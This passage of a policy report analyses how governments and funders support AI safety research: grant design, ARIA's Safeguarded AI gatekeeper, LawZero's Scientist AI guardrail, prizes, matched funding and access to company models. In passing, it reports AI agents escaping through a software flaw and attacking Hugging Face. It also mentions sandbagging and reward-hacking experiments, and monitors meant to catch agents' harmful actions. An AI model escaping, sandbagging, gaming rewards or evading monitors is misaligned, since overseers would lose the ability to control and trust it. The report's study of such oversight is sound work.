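| Awards | 60 | 20 | 2 |
| Size of an award | £450,000 on average | Up to £200,000 | Up to £30 million on average |
| Usual length | 6 months to 2 years | About a year | 6 years |

The laboratories should not count as AI safety research, because their main purpose is to make AI cheaper and more useful. One of their aims is to reduce wrong answers, but companies already have good reasons to work on that. However, the laboratories' terms are much better suited to building up a field than the Alignment Project's. Each laboratory can plan for six years and has £2 million for at least ten doctoral students, while the Alignment Project does not pay for doctoral training.

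It is too early to judge the Alignment Project or the Systemic AI Safety Grants by their results. The Alignment Project's two-year projects will not finish until 2028, and the Systemic AI Safety Grants only recently completed their first year. Alignment Project grant holders must send the institute a final report, which its staff will compare with what the team promised. This comparison will show whether a team did the work, but not whether the work was worth doing or would have happened without the grant.

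To find out how much difference its grants make, the institute could spend a few years following the 41 shortlisted teams that got no money and compare their work with that of the 60 winners, especially the winners that the panel ranked lowest. Jacob and Lefgren did this for American medical research in *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (2011). Scientists who narrowly won a standard NIH grant published only about one more paper over the next five years than those who narrowly missed, probably because many of the losers found money elsewhere. Alignment research has fewer other funders, so a grant may make a larger difference.

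### How well reviewers choose

Most evidence on peer review comes from medicine. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018), Pier and colleagues recreated the NIH's review process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. Different reviewers' scores for the same application were no more similar than scores for different applications.

Reviewers seem able to tell good proposals from weak ones, but not to rank the good ones. In *Big names or big ideas*, Li and Agha (2015) examined more than 130,000 grants that the NIH had funded. Among applicants with similar records, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations. In *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalysed the proposals in the top fifth and found that scores were poor predictors of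 which would do best.

The Alignment Project was in this position with its 101 shortlisted proposals. Some funders choose by lottery in such cases. Since 2022, the British Academy, which supports the humanities and social sciences, has awarded its small grants by drawing lots among proposals that its reviewers judge good enough. A lottery would save time on the final assessment and make the comparison between winners and losers much more reliable. But a minister might find it hard to defend a lottery for grants of up to £1 million.

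Panels may also be too cautious. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues assigned medical research proposals to reviewers at random. Reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals, and also to proposals close to their own speciality, perhaps because they could see more of the flaws. The Alignment Project listed innovation among its tests, which should help, but making proposals pass all five tests works against it. Suppose a panel has a 10% chance of wrongly failing a good proposal on each test, and that these mistakes are independent. The proposal's chance of getting through is then:

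0.9⁵ = 59%

A review panel is more likely to reject an unusual idea than a familiar one as infeasible, even when the idea has other merits. Still, the awards to Silverstein, Ganguli and the economists suggest that this panel was willing to take some risks.

### Longer grants and newcomers

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011), the best-known study of grant conditions, compares two groups of successful American biologists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private foundation, supported one group for five years at a time, let them change direction, and was patient with early failures. The other group had won prestigious early-career prizes and relied mainly on NIH grants, which were shorter and tied to a specific project. After adjusting for earlier achievements, the study found that the foundation's scientists published 39% more papers than expected and 96%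 more papers among the most cited 1%. They also had more flops, as would be expected if they were trying riskier things.

The foundation also gave its scientists more money and prestige, so the extra papers did not necessarily come from freedom alone. It also picked exceptional people, which is easier in biology, where mid-career scientists have long records, than in a field as young as AI safety. But the finding is evidence against short grants with monthly milestones, like the Alignment Project's. For projects it funds directly, the institute recommends only four to six months. Because models change every few months, funders should make decisions quickly, but they don't need to keep projects short. A researcher with five years of money and permission to change the plan can adapt to new models, whereas a fixed plan would require them to finish work on an outdated problem.

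Funders also have to persuade scientists to enter the field. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) studied NIH grants reserved for particular subjects and estimated how much more money it would take to attract scientists whose previous work was less similar to the subject. Even a small change of direction required a substantial increase. The extra cost may still be worth paying, because the scientists who applied for these targeted grants tended to be more productive.

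Machine-learning researchers can move into alignment more easily than economists can, so a funder that wants both should expect to pay economists more or ask less of them at first. A research sponsor who already knows the field can help newcomers, who otherwise spend months finding out which problems other people have already solved. A six-month grant may run out before a newcomer has done anything useful.

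Money for a new subject also tempts scientists to relabel their existing work, so the 800 applications overstate how many people were ready to change what they do. A better measure would be how many of the 60 teams are still working on alignment two years after their grants end, although that depends partly on whether anyone offers them another grant.

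## Programme managers, large grants to one organisation, and matched funding

Committees that award research grants tend to mark down unusual ideas. DARPA avoids this by letting one person choose what to fund. Other governments have copied the arrangement, including Britain with ARIA and Germany with SPRIND.

### How the DARPA model works

A DARPA programme starts with a manager, usually a scientist or engineer hired from a university or company for three to five years. The manager writes a thesis describing something that technology cannot yet do and explaining why it may soon be possible. Managers test their plans against a list of questions from George Heilmeier, who ran DARPA in the 1970s. The questions include who would care if the programme succeeded and what "mid-term and final exams" would test whether it was working.

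Once DARPA's leaders approve the thesis, the manager invites proposals and funds several teams, often with rival approaches to the same goal. Outside experts give advice, but the manager decides how far to follow it. Each contract sets milestones, and when a team misses one, the manager can end its funding and give the money to a team that is doing better. The programme usually ends after about four years, and the manager leaves at around the same time. Managers therefore have little reason to keep funding a failing project to protect their careers, though DARPA loses their knowledge when they go.

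Individual managers seem to choose differently from committees. In *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, Goldstein and Kearney studied ARPA-E, the US Department of Energy's version of DARPA. ARPA-E asks reviewers to score proposals but lets its programme directors overrule them. The directors favoured proposals that divided the reviewers, particularly if at least one reviewer rated them highly. A committee that ranked proposals by average score would have rejected some of these.

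Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues (2019) conclude in *Funding Breakthrough Research* that the model suits research with a practical purpose, on a technology young enough to improve quickly, in a field where companies and other funders fail to develop good ideas. Companies can improve a mature technology themselves, and without a practical purpose a manager has no goal to set milestones against. The agency also has to be free of ordinary hiring and contracting rules, and its managers need real authority. These conclusions come mainly from the history of DARPA and its imitators, since nobody has run a controlled comparison.

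AI safety has a practical purpose and is a young field. It also partly meets the last condition, because companies develop the safety ideas that improve their products and neglect many others. The main difficulty is setting milestones, since a manager needs a way to tell which teams are failing before cutting them off. DARPA's own AI programmes mostly avoided this difficulty by choosing measurable problems, such as resisting doctored images.

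### How Safeguarded AI was meant to work

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme applies the DARPA model to AI safety. It has £59 million over four years, according to ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024). The programme's first director, the software engineer David Dalrymple, wanted a "gatekeeper" that would let a powerful AI system act on the world only if somebody had proved mathematically that its actions were safe enough.

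Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, suggested balancing an electricity grid as an early use. It would work roughly like this:

1. Engineers, helped by AI, write a mathematical model of the grid, including what they are unsure about, such as tomorrow's demand.
2. They write a specification, which states how much risk is acceptable.
3. An AI system learns to control the simulated grid, and another searches for a proof that this controller meets the specification.
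4. A small, simple program checks the proof.
5. When the controller is running the real grid, a monitor compares events with the model. If they diverge, or if the proof no longer applies, a more cautious backup controller takes over.

The specification might set a limit like this one, where ε is a very small number:

P(the controller harms someone who would have been safe if it had done nothing) ≤ ε

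Nobody has to trust the AI that finds the proof, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. The proof would also cover every starting condition that the model allows, whereas testers can only try a sample. Engineers would still have to trust the checking program, the model and the specification, so Dalrymple wanted people to be able to read and audit all three.

He also hoped to change international politics. In his simplified model, rival powers are each willing to keep powerful AI behind gatekeepers only if this takes less than 15 years of research and yields more than 5% of the value that unrestricted AI would produce. A convincing demonstration might persuade governments that both conditions could be met. The numbers depend heavily on his assumptions, but this reasoning is why an agency with £59 million thought it could affect a global race.

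ARIA divided the work into technical areas. One would build the mathematical language and software, another would adapt AI models to write models and find proofs, and a third would try the results in real industries. The table also includes a smaller set of projects on who should decide which risks are acceptable:

| Part of the programme | Money announced | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical theory | £3.5 million | Continues, with 22 projects |
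| Public decisions about risk | £3.4 million | Continues |
| Machine learning | £18 million | ARIA cancelled it in 2025 and moved the money to tools |
| Applications | £5.4 million for a first phase | First phase continues, but ARIA replaced the second with cybersecurity projects |

Researchers on the 22 theory projects listed in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* are supposed to produce one shared definition of the language, rather than compete as DARPA's teams often do. Many of them specialise in category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. Dalrymple planned to judge them largely by how much they built on each other's work. This makes sense for theory, but gives the director less opportunity to drop the weaker half of the projects.

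### Whether anyone can model the world well enough

Critics doubt that the method can work for open-ended tasks. Andrew Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that a proof is about symbols, and applies to the physical world only as far as the symbols describe it accurately. An electricity grid has known equations and thousands of sensors, but an assistant told to grow a business deals with customers, rivals, laws and other people's software, and nobody has equations for those. Nobody can list every outcome that should count as harm, either.

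Dalrymple partly accepted this. He wanted early applications to be problems that scientists already understand and can measure, and whose outcomes are not too sensitive to small differences in starting conditions. He also replied that a model can give a range of possibilities instead of an exact prediction, and that a proof covering the whole range is valid even if nobody knows which possibility will occur. AI could do much of the modelling, which has been too slow and expensive for people to do alone.

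But a range wide enough to include everything customers and rivals might do would probably also include disasters that no proof could rule out. Dalrymple's answer was to keep general-purpose AI away from such tasks. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), the call for proposals on machine learning, describes a secure facility that would contain the most capable AI and release only narrower systems with guarantees. The plan therefore depended on the most dangerous models staying inside such facilities, but companies have sold increasingly capable agents to the public.

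Software is much easier to model than a business, because a program is already a precise set of instructions. DARPA demonstrated this in its HACMS programme, which used proofs to protect vehicles, including a helicopter, from hackers. Attackers tried for a long time to break into the verified parts and failed. Such proofs still depend on assumptions. The designers of seL4, the verified operating-system core that HACMS used, assumed that the hardware worked as described, but in 2018 researchers revealed that many ordinary processors leaked secrets through small differences in timing. Nora Ammann, who now directs Safeguarded AI, concedes that getting specifications and assumptions right for real systems is still very hard (Ammann, in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*).

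### What ARIA dropped, and why

The £18 million for machine learning would have gone to a single new non-profit organisation in Britain. ARIA excluded companies and universities because it did not expect them to meet its standards of governance and security. It wanted a board whose only mission was to make decisions in humanity's interest, and it allowed applicants up to 40 pages for questions about the organisation but only 10 for technical questions. It also asked for evidence that other funders would add at least 20%, or £3.6 million.

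ARIA stopped the competition at about the time applications were due, on 1 October 2025. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says the last four or five leading models had all been more capable than he expected. He now thought companies would soon produce most of what the new organisation was supposed to build, and that he would probably choose none of the applicants. He mentioned this to ARIA's chief technology officer, who suggested stopping immediately, and the chief executive agreed.

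Few public funders could have made that decision so easily. A research council would probably have finished the competition and might have felt obliged to fund the best applicant. Dalrymple's reason was also good, because public money adds little when it pays for work companies would do anyway.

The decision had drawbacks, though. ARIA had paid up to five teams for three and a half months to prepare full proposals, and others may have applied at their own expense. The organisation was also supposed to provide a secure laboratory whose board did not answer to investors, which companies were not about to supply. Under ARIA's timetable, the organisation was to take over maintenance of the programme's software in 2027. Ammann lists that maintenance as an open question in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026.

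In 2026 ARIA also dropped the second phase of applications, which would have included products for industries such as energy and medicine. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme had assumed that high-risk AI might not become openly available, and this turned out to be wrong. Ammann also favours the new direction because she thinks governments are now less likely to agree on gatekeepers in time, so she wants to make society more resilient instead.

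The new projects will use AI to write important software together with proofs that it is secure. "Blue teams" will each get between £2.5 million and £3.5 million, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, a notice for applicants, while a "red team" tries to break what they build. The blue teams will work in eight-week cycles, short enough to let them use newer AI models. But ARIA has been slower to start these projects than to stop others. The first call closed on 1 July 2026, and ARIA had not announced the winners by 3 December. The Alignment Project's panel took about as long.

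Verified software would have helped in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped through a flaw in ordinary software, but it would not have made the agents less inclined to escape. In about two years, Safeguarded AI has moved from controlling what AI does towards protecting computers from it. The new work is still AI safety research, but it is closer to what software companies and their customers already want. The programme ends in December 2027, so ARIA has little time left to show that it chose well.

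### Canada and Germany's grant to LawZero

On 16 September 2026, Canada and Germany promised up to C$300 million to LawZero, the non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025. The full amount would be six times what Canada set aside for its AI safety institute over five years, and more than five times what the Alignment Project gave to 60 teams.

The grant followed several months of preparation. In February, Canada and Germany signed a joint declaration that named LawZero's work as a possible subject for cooperation (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*, 2026). That month Canada also signed a letter of intent to support LawZero, which was trying to raise enough money to employ more than 200 people (Hemmadi, *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand*, 2026).

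LawZero (2026) announced that the governments would together provide up to C$300 million, but did not say how much each country would pay, over how many years, or on what conditions. It also named no outside body to judge the work. "Up to" could mean that the governments will pay in stages as LawZero meets its targets, or that they have not settled the amount. BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, reported that LawZero had "secured" the C$300 million, a stronger claim than the announcement made.

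LawZero will use the money to hire researchers, open an office in Berlin and build its own computing centre in Canada with two Canadian companies. It is developing a system called Scientist AI, which is supposed to explain the world and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own. The system could serve as a guardrail for other companies' agents. Before an agent acted, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause harm, and block it if the probability was too high.

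This resembles ARIA's gatekeeper, and Bengio joined Safeguarded AI as its scientific director in 2024. The main difference is that Scientist AI would learn its model of the world from data and give estimates, whereas Dalrymple mostly wanted a proof and a model that people could audit. Learning from data makes open-ended tasks more feasible, but it weakens the guarantee. Even if the estimates were perfect, a one-in-a-million limit on each action's chance of harm would allow up to one harmful action a day, on average, from agents that took a million actions a day. The estimates might also be least reliable in unfamiliar situations, where they matter most. LawZero still has to show that large-scale training does not give Scientist AI hidden goals.

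The governments have other aims for the grant besides safety. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, said it would strengthen the country's "sovereign AI capacity", and Mélanie Joly, the industry minister, mentioned jobs. These aims may make the funding easier to defend if interest in AI safety fades, but they could also lead ministers to keep funding an unsuccessful project because it employs people in Montreal and Berlin. BetaKit reports that LawZero chose to be a non-profit partly to protect itself from government pressure. Resisting that pressure will be harder when two governments provide most of its money.

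### One large bet or several smaller ones

There are good reasons to give one organisation so much money. Training a large model from scratch is expensive, and thirty university groups with C$10 million each could not do it separately. A single organisation can also start quickly and keep its researchers together for years. Bengio's reputation probably helps it recruit people who could earn more at a company.

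The case for spreading the money depends on how much a smaller team can achieve. Suppose C$300 million gives one idea a 10% chance of success. A government could instead give C$30 million each to ten teams with unrelated ideas. If each had a chance *p*, the chance that at least one succeeded would be:

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

If *p* were also 10%, the chance would be 65%. Ten small teams would have better odds than the single large one even if each had only a 1.1% chance. But if no idea can work without C$300 million of computing power, *p* is zero. The ideas would also share some weaknesses, so their failures would not be independent and spreading the money would help less.

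LawZero's plan to build a new kind of AI will probably need a lot of computing power eventually, but it may not need all of it at the start. In July 2026 Germany's SPRIND (2026) chose ten teams to compete in a €125 million challenge to build AI laboratories that could rival American and Chinese ones. The challenge is about capability rather than safety, but like LawZero's plan, it involves developing new kinds of AI at great expense.

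Canada and Germany could still reduce their risk by paying in stages. An early test might use recordings of agents whose harmful actions are already known, such as recordings of the 2026 incidents that LawZero had not seen. If Scientist AI caught no more harmful actions than an ordinary monitoring model that costs far less, the governments could withhold the remaining money. Companies may also overtake LawZero's technology before it is ready, a risk suggested by ARIA's reason for cancelling its machine-learning work. LawZero's best reply is that companies are building agents and have little reason to develop a capable system without goals.

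### Prizes and promises to buy

A government unsure which idea will work can offer to pay for a result. It can offer a prize to whoever first meets a stated goal, or make an advance purchase commitment, which is a promise to buy a set amount of a product at a set price if anyone makes it. Taxpayers spend little if everyone fails, and the government doesn't have to pick a team in advance.

In 2004, DARPA offered $1 million for a driverless vehicle that could cross a desert course of about 140 miles. No vehicle got further than eight miles. DARPA doubled the prize, and the following year five vehicles completed a similar course. Anyone could see which vehicles had finished. The teams also spent a good deal of their own and their sponsors' money.

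Purchase commitments work better when developers also have to build factories. From 2007, five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to buy pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) reports that more than 150 million children received the vaccines, which saved an estimated 700,000 lives. However, companies had nearly finished developing the first vaccines when the commitment began, so the programme is better evidence that purchase commitments expand supply than that they produce discoveries.

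Both methods require a test that the government can write down beforehand. Judging the results can be difficult even when the goal seems precise. In 1714 the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a way to find a ship's longitude to within half a degree. John Harrison's watch was much more accurate than that on a voyage to Jamaica in 1761, but the judges suspected luck. They demanded another voyage and then copies of the watch, and Harrison received the last of his money only in 1773.

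AI safety prizes have had the more basic problem of how to prove that a solution works. In 2022 the Alignment Research Center, an American non-profit, offered prizes for ways to make an AI system report what it really knows. It received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000 for promising ideas rather than a solution. The judges tested each proposal by looking for a situation in which it would fail, which could prove that a method was inadequate but not that it worked.

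A prize would suit a narrower result, such as a secure enclosure that hackers cannot escape, or the verified software that ARIA is now funding. A proof checker returns the same result whoever runs it, though experts would still have to agree on the specification before the competition opened. A purchase commitment could support monitoring tools. A government that uses AI agents might, for example, promise to buy any monitor that catches 99% of planted attacks and raises few false alarms. It would have to keep the attacks secret and change them often, or suppliers would build monitors that detected only those attacks.

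Neither method pays anyone's salary during the research. Large companies can wait for a prize, but a small non-profit may need a grant first, and a doctoral student will.

### Quadratic matching

Governments also use matched funding, in which they add to money from others, to learn which research other people consider worth paying for. ARIA's demand for £3.6 million from outside funders was partly a test of this kind. Trout would use his proposed fee on large training runs to match what developers contribute to shared safety research. He recommends a formula from Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2019), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, that rewards a project for having many supporters:

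total funding = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

Here c₁ is the first developer's contribution, c₂ is the second's, and so on. If three developers each give £1 million, the square root of each contribution is 1,000, so the total is 3,000², or £9 million. The developers pay £3 million of this and the state adds the other £6 million. If one developer gives the whole £3 million, the total is £3 million and the state adds nothing.

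The formula looks odd, but it offsets developers' tendency to pay too little for shared research. Under quadratic matching, an extra pound from developer *i* raises the project's funding by:

(√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ) ÷ √cᵢ

With three equal contributors this is £3. Each developer will therefore keep giving until another pound of research is worth only a third of a pound to it. Another pound is then worth one pound to the three of them together, which is the right point to stop. A project that helps only one developer gets no subsidy, because that developer already has reason to pay for it.

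This calculation counts only the benefits to developers and leaves out the public, which would gain most from research that prevents a disaster. Trout's fee is meant to correct this by charging developers less when research makes AI less dangerous. Without an accurate fee, quadratic matching would put public money into research that several companies already want and would not support research that might embarrass all of them.

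Companies could exploit the formula in two ways. A developer with £3 million could pass it through three companies that it secretly controls, and turn a subsidy of nothing into £6 million. Two real developers could also make a deal. If each gives £1 million to its own favourite project, neither project gets a subsidy. If each instead gives £500,000 to both projects, each project receives:

(√500,000 + √500,000)² = £2 million

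The two projects now have £4 million in total, and the state has paid half, even though neither developer has to care about the other's project. Trout recognises both dangers and wants basic defences against them. Fake contributors would be fairly easy to find among the handful of companies that can train frontier models, because a government can check who owns them. Deals would be harder to detect, since a few companies that interact regularly can keep to an informal bargain, and two companies may want the same research without having made a deal.

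The cost could also rise quickly. If ten developers gave £1 million each to the same project, the formula would require £90 million from the state. A government would have to cap the total and reduce every subsidy in proportion, which would weaken the incentive to contribute. Trout concedes that the method needs more testing. Gitcoin, a platform that has used it since 2019 to fund open-source software, has repeatedly had to check for donors with multiple accounts. A government could begin with a few million pounds and several projects proposed by independent researchers, and compare companies' contributions with those made under an ordinary pound-for-pound match.

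## Dependence on AI companies for models, computing power and staff

A public research programme for AI safety would have to get the models it studies from the companies it examines, because no public laboratory in Britain or the United States trains frontier models. Public researchers therefore depend on what companies let them see. By contrast, NASA owned its rockets, and the Human Genome Project could itself sequence the genes whose data Celera released only under contract. AI companies also own most of the computing power that large experiments need, and can pay more than a government for the staff to run those experiments.

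### What each level of access allows

Access ranges from an ordinary customer's account to a desk inside the company:

| What outsiders get | What they can study | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The public interface, for sending requests and reading answers | What a model can do, and how easily people get round its safeguards | Why it gave a particular answer |
| Fine-tuning, meaning further training on the company's computers | Whether a model has hidden abilities, and whether its safeguards survive retraining | What the retraining changed inside the model |
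| Internal states, the numbers a model computes as it works | Whether a model recognises that it is in a test | Parts of the model the company does not expose |
| Weights | All the model's workings, on the researchers' own machines | How training produced them |
| Training data and earlier versions of the model | Which part of training caused a behaviour | How the company uses and supervises the model |
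| A place inside the company | Internal use, monitoring, and what the staff know | Whatever the company still withholds |

A good deal of safety research requires only a customer's account. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) points out that researchers can develop evaluations and search for weaknesses through a model's API. Interpretability research requires access to a model's weights, but it may not need the newest models, whose weights companies guard most closely.

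Even customers' access to the newest models is becoming less certain. Resolution, Irving's non-profit, expects companies to keep some of their best models from general release for long periods, and thinks they may share them only with organisations that have invested heavily in security.

Fine-tuning can reveal things that researchers would miss if they only asked a model questions, such as the hidden abilities in the British institute's sandbagging experiment. When researchers have the weights, the company also can't see which questions they ask or replace the model halfway through a study.

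To find out why a model misbehaves, researchers often need to know how the company trained it. An outsider with only the finished model could not have repeated Anthropic's experiment on reward hacking. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. An unreleased model might also do harm inside the company, for instance by interfering with the training of its successor. Apollo's point about timing is sound, although its business is evaluating models and it would gain from wider access.

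### Testing agreements and embedded evaluators

Governments have so far relied mainly on voluntary agreements for access to companies' models. In 2024 the American testing centre agreed with OpenAI and Anthropic that it could test their models before and after release. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* describes the centre's first joint test with the British institute, on an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model completed 90% of the hacking tasks at a non-expert level and 36% of those at the next level, and testers got answers that its safeguards should have blocked. The agreements gave governments no legal right to test the models.

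Non-profits gradually gained access to more of the AI companies' internal material. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that, to review part of an Anthropic risk report from February 2026, METR received five passages missing from the public version, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR researchers and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents.

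In September 2026 the companies promised more. Amodei said Anthropic would embed outside evaluators with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. Both companies then signed a voluntary White House accord that included a pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators. By late November they had announced these arrangements, among others:

| Evaluator | Company | Task | Terms |
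|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Assessing the company's risks | Six staff, with roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessors |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Finding out whether models secretly work against their developers | Six people for four months |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Checking the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site |
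| METR | OpenAI | Looking for misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within that run |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging training runs | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |

Anthropic's agreement with METR comes closest to the promise. METR's staff have company computers and office space, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) confirms that METR will publish its results. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, which carries a Reuters report, lists customer data, legally privileged documents and the model's architecture as off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can remove narrowly defined details, and METR may publicly object to the removals. Reuters had reported days earlier that both companies wanted considerable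 control over what evaluators published, and a source said Anthropic had since become more flexible.

OpenAI's evaluators have less freedom. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo Research cannot publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo treats its right to explain the limits of its work as an essential part of the agreement (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026).

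OpenAI also approves in advance which employees Apollo's evaluators may question. According to Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal messages. She told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees help evaluators notice what they have missed. OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no standards yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

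Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, welcomes the agreements but concludes that they fall short of what Altman promised. Mother Jones objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the evaluators examine. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the published terms support the objection.

The limits on talking to staff may do the most damage. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Balesni reports that former colleagues are now afraid to speak, which would leave evaluators able to learn little from them, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

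These arrangements are a start, but a public programme could not simply copy them. The evaluators are private organisations chosen by the companies, and they mostly judge particular models and safeguards rather than develop new methods. A university team with a government grant would still have no way to get access. The European Union's Digital Services Act lets researchers apply for data held by the largest online platforms, and a regulator, not the platform, decides who qualifies. A similar law for AI could give researchers access to training records and internal models, with stricter security rules because stolen weights could do much more harm than most platform data.

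### Computing power and open-weight models

Public researchers have very little computing power by company standards. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated in *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (2025) that OpenAI spent about $5 billion that year on computing for research and development. Congress gave the National AI Research Resource $30 million for 2026:

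$30 million ÷ $5 billion = 0.6%

Britain has invested more relative to its size. Its Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol cost £225 million and has 5,448 Nvidia chips, but the AI company xAI opened its Colossus data centre in 2024 with about 100,000 of them.

These comparisons overstate how much computing power safety research needs, because much of the research does not involve training a frontier model. Resolution calls for computing power for small and medium-sized experiments and plans "no large training runs". A programme could do a lot with a few per cent of one company's computing budget, but public researchers do not have even that much.

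Researchers who can't get a company's model can use an open-weight one, which anyone can download, inspect and retrain without permission. Open-weight models are weaker than the best closed ones, though not hopelessly so. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, combines several tests into one index. Claude Opus 5.5 led it in September 2026 with 58, according to the company's page on the model. Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company, claimed 46.3 for its MiMo-V2.6-Pro, ahead of other open-weight models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026).

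A gap of about 12 points is hard to convert into months, but Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models were about three months behind on average. If that is still true, the lag is much shorter than most research grants, so it should hardly matter to someone developing a new interpretability method. But a model that is three months behind is a poor guide to what the newest agents will do, because the length of the tasks that agents can complete doubles in that time at METR's estimated rate.

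Open weights also leave much of the training hidden, because most developers do not release their training data or environments. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, publishes the data and intermediate versions of its OLMo models, but these models are far less capable than the best ones. The best open-weight models now come from Chinese companies, which could stop releasing them. Even if they continue, studying a Chinese model cannot show exactly why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

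A sensible programme would do most of its early work on open-weight models and ask companies for access only when a result looked important enough to check on a frontier model. Companies would probably accept a few well-prepared requests more readily than a request for general access.

### Competition for researchers

The British institute advertised £145,000 (about $193,000) for its most senior technical grade. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's employees received an average of about $1.5 million each in shares that year, nearly eight times as much, on top of their salaries. A few very large awards probably raise the average, but a government could not come close to matching it under ordinary pay rules.

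National programmes now compete for staff with new private laboratories as well as established AI companies. *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Singh, 2026) cites The Economist's count of 29 such laboratories, which raised $23 billion between them. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, raised $8 billion of this. Few of the new laboratories mainly do safety research, but they recruit many of the same people.

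Safety non-profits have also become much richer. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, seven times CAISI's budget for the year. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) describes a smaller increase in funding at another research group.

The largest of these sums went to Resolution, which announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Of this, $108 million is firm and $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs. Coefficient Giving's chief executive called it the foundation's biggest grant for technical AI safety, according to Pirate Wires (2026). At October exchange rates, the grant is worth about £120 million, as much as the British government promised its entire institute that month.

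Irving has left the British government and is now Resolution's chief scientist, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviewed him for its podcast.

Resolution pays well above what universities and other non-profits offer, though it does not try to match the shares that AI companies give their staff. It plans to have 40 to 80 people within two years. It has not announced how long the grant will last, but if the firm part covered 50 people for three years, it would provide:

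$108 million ÷ (50 × 3) = $720,000 per person per year

The grant would have to pay for computing and offices as well as salaries. Resolution also got the money quickly, six weeks after first speaking to the foundation, while the Alignment Project took 205 days from opening its call for applications to announcing its awards.

Irving's departure is a loss to the British institute, but not necessarily to the public. Resolution intends to publish openly by default, after checking for dangerous findings, and will pass some of its grant on to other researchers. It may do more alignment research than the same people could have done as civil servants. But the government loses people who can advise ministers, judge grant applications and deal with companies as equals.

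Resolution admits that it may worsen the shortage of experienced researchers, and it does not plan to hire people who still need a lot of supervision. Training newcomers is therefore a better use of public money than trying to outbid other employers for established researchers. Many of the trainees would later leave for companies or non-profits, but they would still be working on AI safety.

### Whether safety researchers should leave the companies

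If a public programme managed to recruit researchers from AI companies, it might make those companies less safe. Ho and colleagues raised this concern about their own proposal for an international AI Safety Project, modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and ITER, an international nuclear fusion experiment. The project would have its own engineers and large amounts of computing power, and leading developers would agree to give it access to their models.

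Ho and colleagues worried that researchers might understand AI systems less well if they no longer worked beside the people who build them. Companies also need their own safety experts to put new methods into practice. The paper had several authors at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, which stood to lose staff, but the concern is reasonable. RLHF spread quickly partly because its inventors worked for companies that could use it.

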